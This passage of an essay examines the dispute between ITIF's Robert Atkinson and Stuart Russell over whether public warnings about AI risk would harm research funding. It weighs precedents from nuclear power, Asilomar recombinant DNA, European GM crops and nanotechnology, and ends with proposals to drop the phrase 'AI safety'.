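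They then argued, against Atkinson, that the danger to funding came from neglecting safety rather than from discussing it. If nobody worked out how to keep AI systems under control, a failure might "dent public confidence" and slow the research. Their example was the Flash Crash, the sudden plunge of the American stock market in 2010, which they described as a localised failure of control. They thought the hardest questions might take decades to answer, so research on them should begin long before anyone needed the results.

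On weapons, they pointed out that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and that both sciences went on to flourish. This is a fair answer to the fear that any restriction will cripple a field. But it helps less with the first nomination than with the second, because banning one use of biology is very different from warning that the main goal of biology might kill everyone.

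The reply ended with a moral objection. They said Atkinson appeared to suggest that researchers "should hide potential risks to humanity" to avoid any chance of losing money. If he had meant that, the objection would be decisive regardless of the effect on funding, because it is wrong for a scientist to conceal a danger to the public to protect a grant.

In ITIF's account of the panel, Atkinson warned against "harping on" threats and against doomsday scenarios, which is a complaint about emphasis and not quite an objection to discussing the risk. Russell and Tegmark also wrote that ITIF considered safety research unnecessary, although Atkinson had told Russell in June that it should already be happening. Their claim had some basis, since the nomination report called it "premature" to worry. The distinction between discussing a risk and harping on it may also be of little use to someone who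 believes that the risk is human extinction, because it is hard to see how they could state that belief without describing a doomsday scenario.

### The award in January 2016

After a month of public voting, ITIF announced on 19 January 2016 that the AI alarmists had won with 27 per cent, the largest share among ten candidates, though nearly three quarters of the voters had chosen another. Anyone could vote in the online poll, so it measured the mood of people who visited a think tank's website. It can't show whether the wider public feared AI or resented people who did.

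The announcement was milder than the nomination. Atkinson said that "of course" he did not think Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk, including research on safety. He objected to language such as Musk's remark about "summoning the demon".

The prediction had also become milder. In December he had said that continued alarm could "dry up" funding, but in January he said it was likely to "erode support for more research, development, and adoption". Record investment is good evidence that funding did not dry up, but it is little evidence against the milder claim, since a budget can grow every year and still grow more slowly than it would have without the warnings.

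Lewis Perelman criticized the award in ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, comparing it to the Golden Fleece Awards that Senator William Proxmire gave out from 1975 to 1988 to ridicule wasteful public spending. Proxmire often targeted government-funded research, and Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, later argued that the fear of public humiliation had made people less willing to take risks. ITIF was using a method with a record of discouraging science. Perelman added that a handful of technology companies supplied most of ITIF's money, which might explain its choice of targets but doesn't affect whether the funding argument is true. He also noted that hardly anyone had paid attention to the awards.

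### Atkinson's report on AI myths

Atkinson made the case at greater length in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths* (June 2016). He disputed five beliefs: that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and exterminate the human race. Only the last is about superintelligence. His objection therefore went well beyond warnings of extinction. In his view, a researcher who dropped that subject and warned about biased software instead would still have been spreading a myth.

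His answer to the fear of extinction was that we would be lucky if machines became "smart enough to make us a sandwich". He argued that progress in computer chips was slowing and that progress in AI outside deep learning was modest. Even if somebody built a machine with human-level intelligence, he thought it would stay under human control, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe". That assumes the builders can tell beforehand whether a machine is safe, which Russell doubted. Russell's usual example was software that maximises clicks, which had passed every commercial test.

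Instead of the precautionary principle, Atkinson recommended an "innovation principle" of assuming that AI will be fundamentally good and dealing with risks "if and when they arise". Engineers handle many faults this way, and it works when they can repair the damage and learn from it. Russell had told the panel a year earlier that AI might resemble climate change, where the harm becomes irreversible past a certain point. If so, waiting until the risks arise may be too late. Atkinson himself said at the panel that researchers should build in precautions now, which fits Russell's view better than it fits the innovation principle.

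Atkinson's estimate of what was at stake is also a little uneven. He says that AI will boost productivity growth "modestly", and that the cost of developing it more slowly would be "enormous". Both can be true, because growth compounds. If AI added half a percentage point a year, to take an invented figure, incomes would be about 16 per cent higher after thirty years (1.005³⁰ ≈ 1.16). But a short delay would cost far less than that, and he does not say how long a delay he expected frightened legislators to cause.

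Atkinson ended by asking for much more public money for AI research, to make the technology more powerful and also "safer, more secure, and more transparent", and he wanted "open and frank discussion" of the challenges. Russell could have agreed with most of that. Atkinson's view of the technology's prospects has barely changed. Although AI systems have now advanced well beyond the sandwich example, he still sees no reason in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (Atkinson, 2026) to expect artificial general intelligence "anytime soon, if ever".

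### Similar complaints from inside AI

Atkinson was not an AI researcher, but some prominent people in the field agreed with at least part of what he said. Many of them made only his first complaint, that the danger is unreal or remote. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is about timing and does not imply that the worriers do any damage. Veloso's doubts at the panel were similar, as were LeCun's and Brooks's doubts about machines turning on their makers.

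Russell replied to Ng that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. When to begin depends on how long the solution will take as well as on how far off the problem is. He also compared AI research to spending heavily on a trip to Mars without asking what people would breathe there. His argument is a sound reason to do safety research, which Atkinson had never opposed, but it doesn't justify talking to newspapers about extinction.

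Etzioni came closer to making the second complaint. He compared the fear of killer robots to the fear felt by weavers who threw their shoes into the looms, and said that "when we don't know, our fearful minds fill in the details". He also thought that gloomy predictions often ignored AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. But in the remarks Russell quotes, he doesn't predict what would happen to budgets.

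Mark Zuckerberg did call talk of AI's dangers harmful in itself. Fortune (2017) reports that he said in a live broadcast that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were "really negative" and in some ways "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg had a limited understanding of the subject. Zuckerberg seems to have worried that people would miss out on AI's benefits. He also had a commercial interest in calming fears about AI, since his company had invested heavily in it. His claim therefore needs checking, though this doesn't imply he was insincere.

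The most considered version of this argument came from a panel of seventeen experts that included Brooks and Etzioni. Their report for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps would slow the technology down or "drive it underground", and would impede "important work on ensuring the safety and reliability of AI technologies". Russell later attacked the report for its remark about superhuman robots.

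Atkinson feared that alarm would leave money only for safety, while the panel feared that it would damage safety work too. The panel may have been thinking more of clumsy regulation than of budgets. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) lists among the panel's main messages that poorly informed regulation would be "a tragic mistake" and that society was spending too little on research into AI's social effects.

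Barbara Grosz, who chaired the project's standing committee, said that openness about the difficulties of designing and using AI "will build trust and avert unjustified fear and suspicion" (Nanowerk, 2016). If she was right, talking frankly about problems can increase support for AI research. But she was referring to practical difficulties, so her remark may not apply to talk of human extinction.

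### The evidence at the time

Fast and Horvitz (2016) gathered the best data on Atkinson's first step in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was and mark any specific hopes or fears. Coverage of AI had risen sharply since 2009, and throughout the thirty years there were two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. But the share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s.

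Atkinson was right that the frightening story was spreading, but wrong if he thought it outweighed the good news, at least in that newspaper. The fear also started from a very low level. Fast and Horvitz counted only 231 mentions of it in three decades, even though they accepted a mention if just one of three readers had marked it. That rule produced some false positives when they tested it on military uses of AI. Newspaper articles are also only a rough substitute for opinion surveys.

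There was almost no evidence for the second step. Fast and Horvitz write that public concerns "can translate into regulatory activity with potentially serious repercussions", but they cite the report of the One Hundred Year Study, whose executive summary simply asserts it. Officials' visible actions point the other way. ITIF itself noted in July 2016 that the White House was about to hold a discussion of AI's social and economic effects (ITIF, 2016), and Grosz and Stone say that their panel's report helped to shape a series of White House workshops. Legislators did not avoid AI later either, and Atkinson himself briefed a Senate forum on it (Atkinson, 2023). None of this proves that they were willing to fund research, since a politician can take a close interest in a technology and still vote to restrict it.

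The third step is about money, and each side had part of the evidence. Russell and Tegmark could point to rising investment, but they needed to compare the funding AI received with the funding it would have received if Musk and Hawking had said nothing, and nobody could observe the second figure. Their examples were also private gifts and commitments, whereas Atkinson's "godfather" was a legislator. A boom in private spending could have hidden a fall in government grants. Neither side produced a figure for public research budgets.

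Atkinson offered even less evidence. He named no grant refused or programme cut because of fear, and he hedged his prediction with "could potentially". His idea that money would go to control instead of capability looks especially weak for 2015. The gifts from Musk and Leverhulme came to $25 million, to be spent over several years. If Soares was right that billions a year went into capabilities, that was at most 2.5 per cent of one year's spending. OpenAI's billion dollars is harder to classify, because its founders wanted both to advance AI and to make it beneficial. On either reading, Musk was paying for more AI while being one of the most vocal people warning about it.

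The fourth step had little support because it depended on the third, which was unsupported. Slower research would delay some benefits, and nobody on the panel denied that those benefits could be large.

The claim that a public failure would harm AI more than any warning is plausible, and it had some support from people who disliked the alarm, as in Etzioni's 1994 paper. Fast and Horvitz also reprint a newspaper's warning that an association with weapons could set off "a backlash that curtails its advancement". But these are also predictions. The Flash Crash is the only failure that Russell and Tegmark named, and they did not say that anyone had cut research on automated trading, or on AI, because of it. When Russell returned to the argument in 2019, he used evidence from outside computing, the decline of nuclear power after its accidents.

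## Nuclear power, gene technology and nanotechnology as precedents

Nobody could yet observe how warnings would affect AI's funding in the long run, so both sides argued from older technologies. The four examples on Russell's 2017 slide, nuclear power, genetically modified organisms, tobacco and global warming, don't all support him. Tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer and sold cigarettes very profitably throughout, and oil companies lost little business to worries about the climate. Those examples show that hiding a danger can kill people, but not that it hurts funding. Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops support him better, because those industries lost business.

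### The mitigation argument and its nuclear example

Russell gave the argument in full in 2019, when he told Etzioni and Zuckerberg that they had the relation between risks and benefits backwards. If people expected no benefits from AI, nobody would pay for the research, and the technology would never become powerful enough to be dangerous. Anyone who takes the danger seriously therefore expects AI to be very useful. He needed an example for the other half of the argument, that the benefits depend on dealing with the risks.

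Russell chose the example of nuclear power, writing that accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) had "severely curtailed" the industry's growth. Italy gave up its reactors in 1990, and four other European countries, including Germany and Spain, later said that they would do the same. From 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. Russell was still comparing AI disasters with Chernobyl in 2026.

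The American slowdown was even sharper. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, the capacity of American reactors grew by about 6.5 million kilowatts a year between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, but did not grow between 1990 and 2003.

But a fall in construction after an accident supports Russell only if the accident caused it, and nuclear plants take so long to build that the timing can mislead. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, written soon after Three Mile Island, put the average construction time at about seven years in 1970 and twelve by the time of the article. Most of the American reactors that opened just before Chernobyl had therefore been ordered by the early 1970s. Orders are a better guide than capacity figures, which would have taken years to reflect the accident even if every buyer had lost interest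 that day.

### Reactor orders before and after Three Mile Island

The same official table gives American orders and cancellations year by year:

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1965 | 29 | 0 |
| 1966–1970 | 88 | 0 |
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 |

Utilities ordered a record 42 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, a 95 per cent drop before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. By the end of 1978, they had also cancelled 53 of the 124 orders they would eventually cancel. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, put that share at 40 per cent and use it to warn against explaining the industry's history by its famous accidents.

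Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. America was therefore going to run out of new reactors around the time of Chernobyl or soon after, even without the accident there. The accidents may still have mattered a great deal by preventing a recovery in orders that might otherwise have come in the 1980s. That claim is weaker than Russell's and much harder to test.

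*Three Mile Island*, by the historian of the American nuclear regulator (Walker, 2004), gives the fullest account of why the market collapsed. The boom had been partly artificial. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to attract other buyers. Westinghouse copied the offer, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Manufacturers were soon designing reactors of 1,100 megawatts when nobody had operated one larger than about 200. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, forecast that America would have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the actual number that year was 104.

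The energy crisis that followed the oil embargo of late 1973 set back nuclear power, although industry executives had expected it to help. Fuel prices drained the utilities' cash and inflation made borrowing more expensive, which hurt nuclear plants most because they cost so much to build. People also started using less electricity than forecasters had predicted. By November 1975, according to Walker, utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine.

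Overestimates of electricity demand hurt utilities badly. Koomey and Hultman report that growth in demand slowed from about 7 per cent a year to about 3 per cent. Over the ten years it might take to plan and build a plant, growth of 7 per cent nearly doubles demand (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97), while growth of 3 per cent raises it by only a third (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). A utility that built for the higher figure would have nearly 50 per cent more capacity than it needed. American utilities usually aim for a reserve of 15 to 20 per cent, but from 1975 to 1984 they had between 30 and 41 per cent. Interest rates rose to around 20 per cent at about the same time as the accident, which made matters worse.

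None of this has anything to do with fear. It looks more like the AI winters.

### Campaigners, regulators and rival industries

Nuclear power also had determined opponents, whom one industry executive called "latter-day Luddites". Some were scientists. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, challenged the safety of emergency cooling systems in 1971. Its leaders thought the press was ignoring them, so in November 1972 they recruited Ralph Nader, America's best-known consumer advocate. He told a television audience of about three million that the risks of nuclear plants outweighed the benefits.

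This resembles the AI dispute more closely than any reactor accident does. Experts warned of a catastrophe that had not happened, a celebrity spread the message, and the industry accused them of opposing progress. If the strong form of the funding argument is right, reactor orders should have fallen quickly. Instead, utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and 42 in 1973, more than in any earlier year. The warnings may have taken longer to have an effect. Walker quotes Forbes magazine, which judged in 1975 that the opponents had "certainly slowed the expansion of nuclear power", and he thinks their arguments substantially affected the industry's fortunes.

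Opponents of nuclear power raised its cost mainly through delay. They contested licences and demanded stricter rules, and each extra year of construction meant another year of interest payments. It is hard to say how much of the rising cost came from this. MIT News reports that Jessika Trancik, Jacopo Buongiorno and colleagues examined fifty years of American construction and found that safety rules were one of many causes of the excess cost. Later plants built to the same design usually cost more than the first. The Cato Institute, which is generally hostile to regulation, concedes that the effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of poor management. It also notes that some of the rules followed accidents, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

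Costs rose in France, Germany and Britain too, though none of them had an accident like Three Mile Island. *Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the industry's own trade body, the World Nuclear Association, calls the accident a "major setback" but attributes the lack of new construction between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas and past delays rather than to fear. Koomey and Hultman conclude that demand, interest rates and the other problems together mattered more than the accident, which is hard to dispute for the United States because the gap in construction began before the accident.

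The strongest evidence on Russell's side concerns Chernobyl. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after 1986 in 34 countries. Once they controlled for national wealth or for each country's own trend, growth had slowed everywhere, but far more in democracies, which gained about one fewer reactor per country each year. They argue that democracies reacted more strongly because fossil-fuel companies and unions could use the public's fear.

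To test this, they matched political donations from fossil-fuel companies with 37,203 votes on nuclear bills by members of the US Congress. After Chernobyl, but not before, the same politician was more likely to vote against nuclear power when these donations rose, and the effect was largest on close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often, but did not speak more about other public safety issues.

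The lobbying results are more convincing than the reactor counts. A reactor that opened in 1987 had typically been approved in the 1970s, so a sudden drop in openings in 1986 cannot mainly reflect customers' reaction to Chernobyl. The American total also kept rising, from 101 at the end of 1986 to 112 in 1990. Construction starts did collapse, however. Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* counts about 19 a year worldwide from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s and only a few a year in the 1990s. It attributes the decline to Chernobyl as well as costs, regulation and arguments over waste.

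### Safety without public trust

Three Mile Island poses a different problem for the mitigation argument, because the mitigation worked. Equipment failed, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and much of the reactor's core melted, but the containment building held. Walker reports that fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, compared with an estimated 7 million at Chernobyl, and most later studies found no effect on cancer rates nearby. Even so, many Americans who had been undecided about building more plants turned against them.

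One explanation favours Russell. The industry and its regulator had regarded a serious accident as "virtually inconceivable" and had passed this confidence on to the public. When the accident came, people watched experts struggle to understand it. The plant's other reactor was undamaged but stood idle for more than six years, partly because investigators discovered that shift supervisors had cheated in their operating exams. This loss of benefits resulted more from a loss of trust than from any injury. In 1963, the trade paper Nucleonics Week had advised the industry to deal "fully and forthrightly" with public concern, because there would be no nuclear power if the public did not accept it.

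Atkinson could also find support in the story. Twelve days before the accident, Columbia Pictures released *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown in which a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Walker concludes that the industry had underestimated the chance of a major accident and that its critics had overstated the likely consequences. People seem to have remembered the critics' version. Two children's books published in 2002 put Three Mile Island in the same series as the sinking of the Titanic.

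The public did, however, distinguish between new reactors and existing ones. In a poll after Chernobyl, 78 per cent of Americans opposed building more reactors, but they also opposed closing the ones they had, by 54 to 41 per cent. American nuclear plants more than doubled their output between 1978 and 1990, and their share of the country's electricity rose from 12.5 to 19 per cent. World nuclear output set a record in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), although nuclear power's share of all electricity had fallen to 9 per cent from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s. Much of the growth has also moved elsewhere. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) finds that 94 per cent of the reactors begun in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design.

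Those lost benefits may have been very large. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned more fossil fuel, which polluted the air. They warn against taking the number literally, and it leaves out any meltdowns that the slowdown prevented. They also find that fear of accidents led utilities to keep old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that such reactors have more accidents. Both sides of the AI dispute can use these findings, Russell to show how much one badly designed Soviet reactor harmed everyone else, and Atkinson to show how much harm an excessive reaction can do.

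### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In his 2015 slides, Russell used a happier example, in which scientists raised the alarm themselves before anything had gone wrong. In July 1974, American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and spread. They admitted that they had no evidence of harm, but asked colleagues around the world to put off the most worrying experiments until they could meet to discuss them, and as far as anyone knows, their colleagues did so.

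About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They decided that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require both sealed laboratories and bacteria too weakened to survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested that the danger was much smaller than Berg's group had feared.

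A public warning from the field's leaders and a pause of about seven months did not ruin gene technology, and an industry followed almost immediately. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Its scientists got bacteria to make human insulin two years later, and American regulators approved the product in 1982.

But they did cause some of the trouble Atkinson predicts. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and the following year Congress considered several bills to regulate the research. Biologists lobbied hard against them and none passed. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had also signed the letter and came to regret it. A sympathiser of Atkinson's could say that the scientists had frightened the public over nothing and were lucky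 to escape legislation.

Critics of Asilomar argue that the biologists mainly wanted to head off legislation by showing that they could regulate themselves. The agenda lends this some support, since the organisers kept to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, which outsiders might have wanted to discuss. Lawyers at the meeting also warned the scientists about their liability if someone got hurt. But this explanation doesn't fit the letter of 1974 very well, because Congress was not then considering any restrictions and the easiest way to avoid its attention would have been to say nothing. Concern about safety probably started the process, and the wish to stay in control grew as politicians took an interest.

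The biologists' motive hardly matters to a researcher worried about funding. If early candour allowed biologists to write their own rules and avoid stricter ones, it was in their interest.

Besides citing Asilomar, Russell pointed out that American regulators enforce a ban on heritable changes to human genes. In 2017 he put it more bluntly: "we don't genetically engineer humans". In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison. One scientist had broken a norm that had held for decades and that most scientists still observe.

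### GM crops in Europe

After Asilomar, gene technology fared differently in agriculture. American farmers began planting GM soya on a large scale in 1996, and unlabelled shipments, mixed with ordinary soya, reached Europe that autumn. Campaigners objected, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and from 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crops for nearly six years. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. By the early 2020s European farmers were growing only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

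ITIF counts this as a victory for alarm over science, while Russell treats it in his slide as a warning to industries that dismiss concerns. The evidence on health favours ITIF. The American National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2016 and found no sign that food from GM crops was more dangerous to eat than other food. Research money also left Europe. The German chemical company BASF announced in 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, because too many Europeans rejected the technology. This is about the clearest case in these histories of public opposition driving research away.

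Russell's reading explains the timing better. British ministers had insisted for years that beef from herds with "mad cow" disease was safe to eat. In March 1996, a few months before the GM soya arrived, they admitted that the disease had probably spread to humans. When officials and the companies selling GM food then gave similar reassurances about it, many Europeans didn't believe them. The companies added to the distrust by resisting labels, which made them look as if they had something to hide.

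Still, Americans heard much the same reassurances about the same crops and mostly ate them without complaint, so dismissing concerns can't be the whole explanation for European opposition. Another reason may be that Europeans had recently been misled about food and Americans had not. It also mattered that the first GM crops made farmers' work easier but offered shoppers almost nothing, so Europeans gave up very little by refusing them.

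### Drexler, Smalley and the money for nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the closest match to AI in one respect, because its most enthusiastic advocate also warned of catastrophe. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time. They might cure diseases and make goods very cheaply. He warned that if they could also copy themselves, they might escape and consume the living world, a possibility that became known as "grey goo".

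Few scientists paid much attention to the danger of tiny robots consuming the planet until April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired magazine that people should give up research that could lead to such robots. President Clinton had just proposed a National Nanotechnology Initiative to fund a wide range of work on very small structures, most of it in chemistry and materials science. The researchers who hoped to receive this federal money now had to answer questions about the robots.

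Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, answered that assemblers were impossible. He argued that a machine controlling a chemical reaction atom by atom would need many tiny "fingers", and that there would be no room for them all because the fingers are themselves made of atoms. He also argued that the atoms being moved would stick to the fingers and could not be released. In an exchange that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and living cells already build proteins in a broadly similar way. Smalley answered that the cell's machinery works in water, which rules out making many of the materials Drexler had promised, and that Drexler had not explained what chemistry could replace it.

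By the end, Smalley and Drexler were arguing about more than chemistry. Smalley had been reading essays by schoolchildren, many of whom took self-copying robots for granted and worried about them. He told Drexler that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children". Smalley had campaigned for the federal programme, and his complaint was a more personal form of the funding argument.

Federal funding for nanotechnology continued to grow. Two days after the date of that issue, President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion over four years. Annual federal spending rose from under $500 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010. Very little of it went to Drexler's programme of building with molecular machines, though his book had done much to make the word "nanotechnology" famous. In 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict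 what such machines would be able to do. It suggested paying for experiments that might settle the matter, but no large programme followed.

Frightening stories did not reduce nanotechnology's budget, but Drexler, the person most associated with them, got almost none of it. Reviewers may have agreed with Smalley's chemical objections to assemblers, or officials may have wanted nothing to do with grey goo. The two motives are hard to separate, because anyone who thought assemblers impossible had no reason to fear them or fund them. By 2004 Drexler was arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines. A young AI researcher who watched this happen would have learned that talking about catastrophe is risky for one's own career, whatever its effect on the field.

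### How far the comparisons extend to AI

Nuclear power shows that an industry can lose public support after an accident that injures almost nobody. But its customers were utilities that had to borrow enormous sums years before a plant earned anything, so a modest increase in doubt could end a project. An AI company can withdraw a faulty system and release another within months. Reactors also produce the same electricity as coal and gas plants, so rival companies and unions had a reason to sustain the public's fear. The nearest equivalent for AI may be workers whose jobs it threatens. More fundamentally, governments and engineers were still there after Chernobyl to redesign reactors and change their minds. The nuclear figures can therefore support Russell's argument about serious but survivable failures, but they are not evidence about the loss of control that worries him most.

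Asilomar is good evidence that a field can discuss its dangers in public and still thrive. But the biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. One public agency paid for most of the work and could attach conditions to its grants, whereas private companies pay for most AI research and compete with one another. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this kind of agreement. Biologists could also test their fears fairly safely, by checking whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Nobody has an equally safe way to find out whether people could control a machine much more intelligent than they are.

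The European rejection of GM crops depended on shoppers having an easy alternative. People often encounter AI in products they already use, and many benefit from it directly, so a boycott would be harder to organise. Distrust of official reassurance could still spread in the same way, especially after a scandal in which such reassurances proved false.

Nanotechnology researchers defended their field by saying that the machine people feared, the assembler, could not exist. Nobody has built one, so the denial has never embarrassed them. Some AI researchers tried the same defence in 2016, when the One Hundred Year Study's panel called superhuman robots probably impossible. A research field can't comfortably depend on this defence, because it works only as long as the technology fails to improve.

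## Proposals to replace the phrase "AI safety"

Researchers who took the danger seriously but worried about how it sounded could describe their work in other words. From 2015 on, people on both sides of the dispute suggested replacements for "AI safety" and the related phrase "AI risk". Some thought these phrases were too frightening, while Russell objected that AI should not need a separate phrase at all.

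### Russell's bridge

Russell told the journal *Science* in 2015 that nobody in civil engineering talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building a bridge means. He hoped that "AI" would one day imply good results in the same way. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, writes in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that Russell wanted the field to give up "building pure intelligence for its own sake" and to change "how practitioners define what they do".

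Russell used the bridge analogy again in his January 2017 slides, under the question "Can we change the way AI defines itself?" By December he was using it to discuss who does the work rather than vocabulary. Conn (2017), in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, reports that he compared AI developers who disclaim responsibility for how people use their products to an engineer who designs a bridge and leaves someone else to worry about whether it stays up. Changing the vocabulary would not necessarily solve this problem, because a company could stop saying "safety" and still leave the checking to another department.

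Civil engineers can leave the standard unsaid because building codes, inspections and the threat of lawsuits already hold them to it. The practice came before the vocabulary, so changing the vocabulary of AI may not change what AI researchers do. Engineers also still speak of structural safety, and aviation and nuclear power, which Russell holds up as models for AI, both have safety specialists and regulators. The analogy is a good argument for making safety part of every designer's job, but a weaker one for abolishing the phrase.

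### From CHAI to the textbook

In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley with colleagues there and at Cornell and Michigan, including Selman. CHAI's stated goal is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". Its mission statement refers to a "problem of control" and never uses the word "safety". According to the statement, the meaning of "beneficial" depends on what humans are like, so the work must draw on the social sciences. At the launch Russell asked for "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions".

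The centre's main funder was more direct about the danger. According to *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550. The foundation explained that Russell seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any mainstream academic of similar seniority. DARPA also contributed. Concern about risk attracted the money here, even though the mission statement presented the work as a better kind of AI.

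Russell's redefinition reached a much wider group in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. FLI's staff drew up a list of principles from published reports and revised it after surveying the participants, who then rewrote it in small groups. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

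According to the first principle, AI research should aim at "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". "Undirected" is an odd word for what Russell feared, since the coffee robot has a definite but wrong direction. The second principle calls for investments in AI to be "accompanied by" funding for research on beneficial use. This research would add to spending on AI, whereas Atkinson had predicted that it would replace that spending.

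The full list in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) doesn't go as far as Russell's analogy. Safety is still a separate item, the sixth, and catastrophic risk appears only in the twenty-first. Daniel Weld, who signed the principles and was Etzioni's co-author on the 1994 paper about safe agents, objected to one against assuming any upper limit on AI's abilities. He agreed with it as stated, but thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon and distracted people from problems such as job losses.

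Russell wrote in slides from 2019, "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI". In the same slides, he planned to make this true through his textbook. In the first three editions, people give the machine its objective, but the fourth would treat the objective as a latent variable, which the machine cannot observe and has to infer from what people do.

His example of the difference is software that labels photographs. Programmers usually treat all mistakes as equally costly, and a company that does so may find that its program has labelled a person as a gorilla. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the program puts the chance of a gorilla at 95 per cent and of a person at 5 per cent. If every mistake costs 1, the answer "gorilla" has an expected cost of only 0.05. But if labelling a person as a gorilla costs 100, the expected costs are:

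- "gorilla": 0.05 × 100 = 5
- "person": 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
- "don't know": 0.5, if admitting ignorance always costs 0.5

The program's best answer is now "don't know." Under Russell's proposal, it would also start out unsure how harmful each error would be, and would ask people about the doubtful cases. This could be called a safety feature, but it also makes the program a better classifier, and it supports his slogan more convincingly than the bridge example does. The slogan less clearly covers research on problems such as containing a machine that is already trying to escape, which nobody would need if the machine had been well designed.

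By 2021, in lecture slides from UC Berkeley, Russell had widened the slogan to "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI". In the talk *AI*, Russell (2024) raised a further objection to the old phrase. He called "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap" because it suggests that AI systems simply arrive and that safety researchers must then tame them. He compared this to a spaceship landing on Earth and somebody getting the job of making its contents safe for humanity. He wanted developers to build systems that are safe by construction.

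A few minutes later in the same talk, Russell called for an international AI safety association to lobby for "the safety community", and for AI safety companies as large as the unsafe ones. This is a little inconsistent, but as long as most of the field works in the old way, the people who want to change it need a name, if only so that funders and legislators can find them. He has kept his original term for the systems he wants to build, and *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* (Cheng, 2025) reports that he was still using it at Oxford in February 2025.

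### Baum on persuading AI developers

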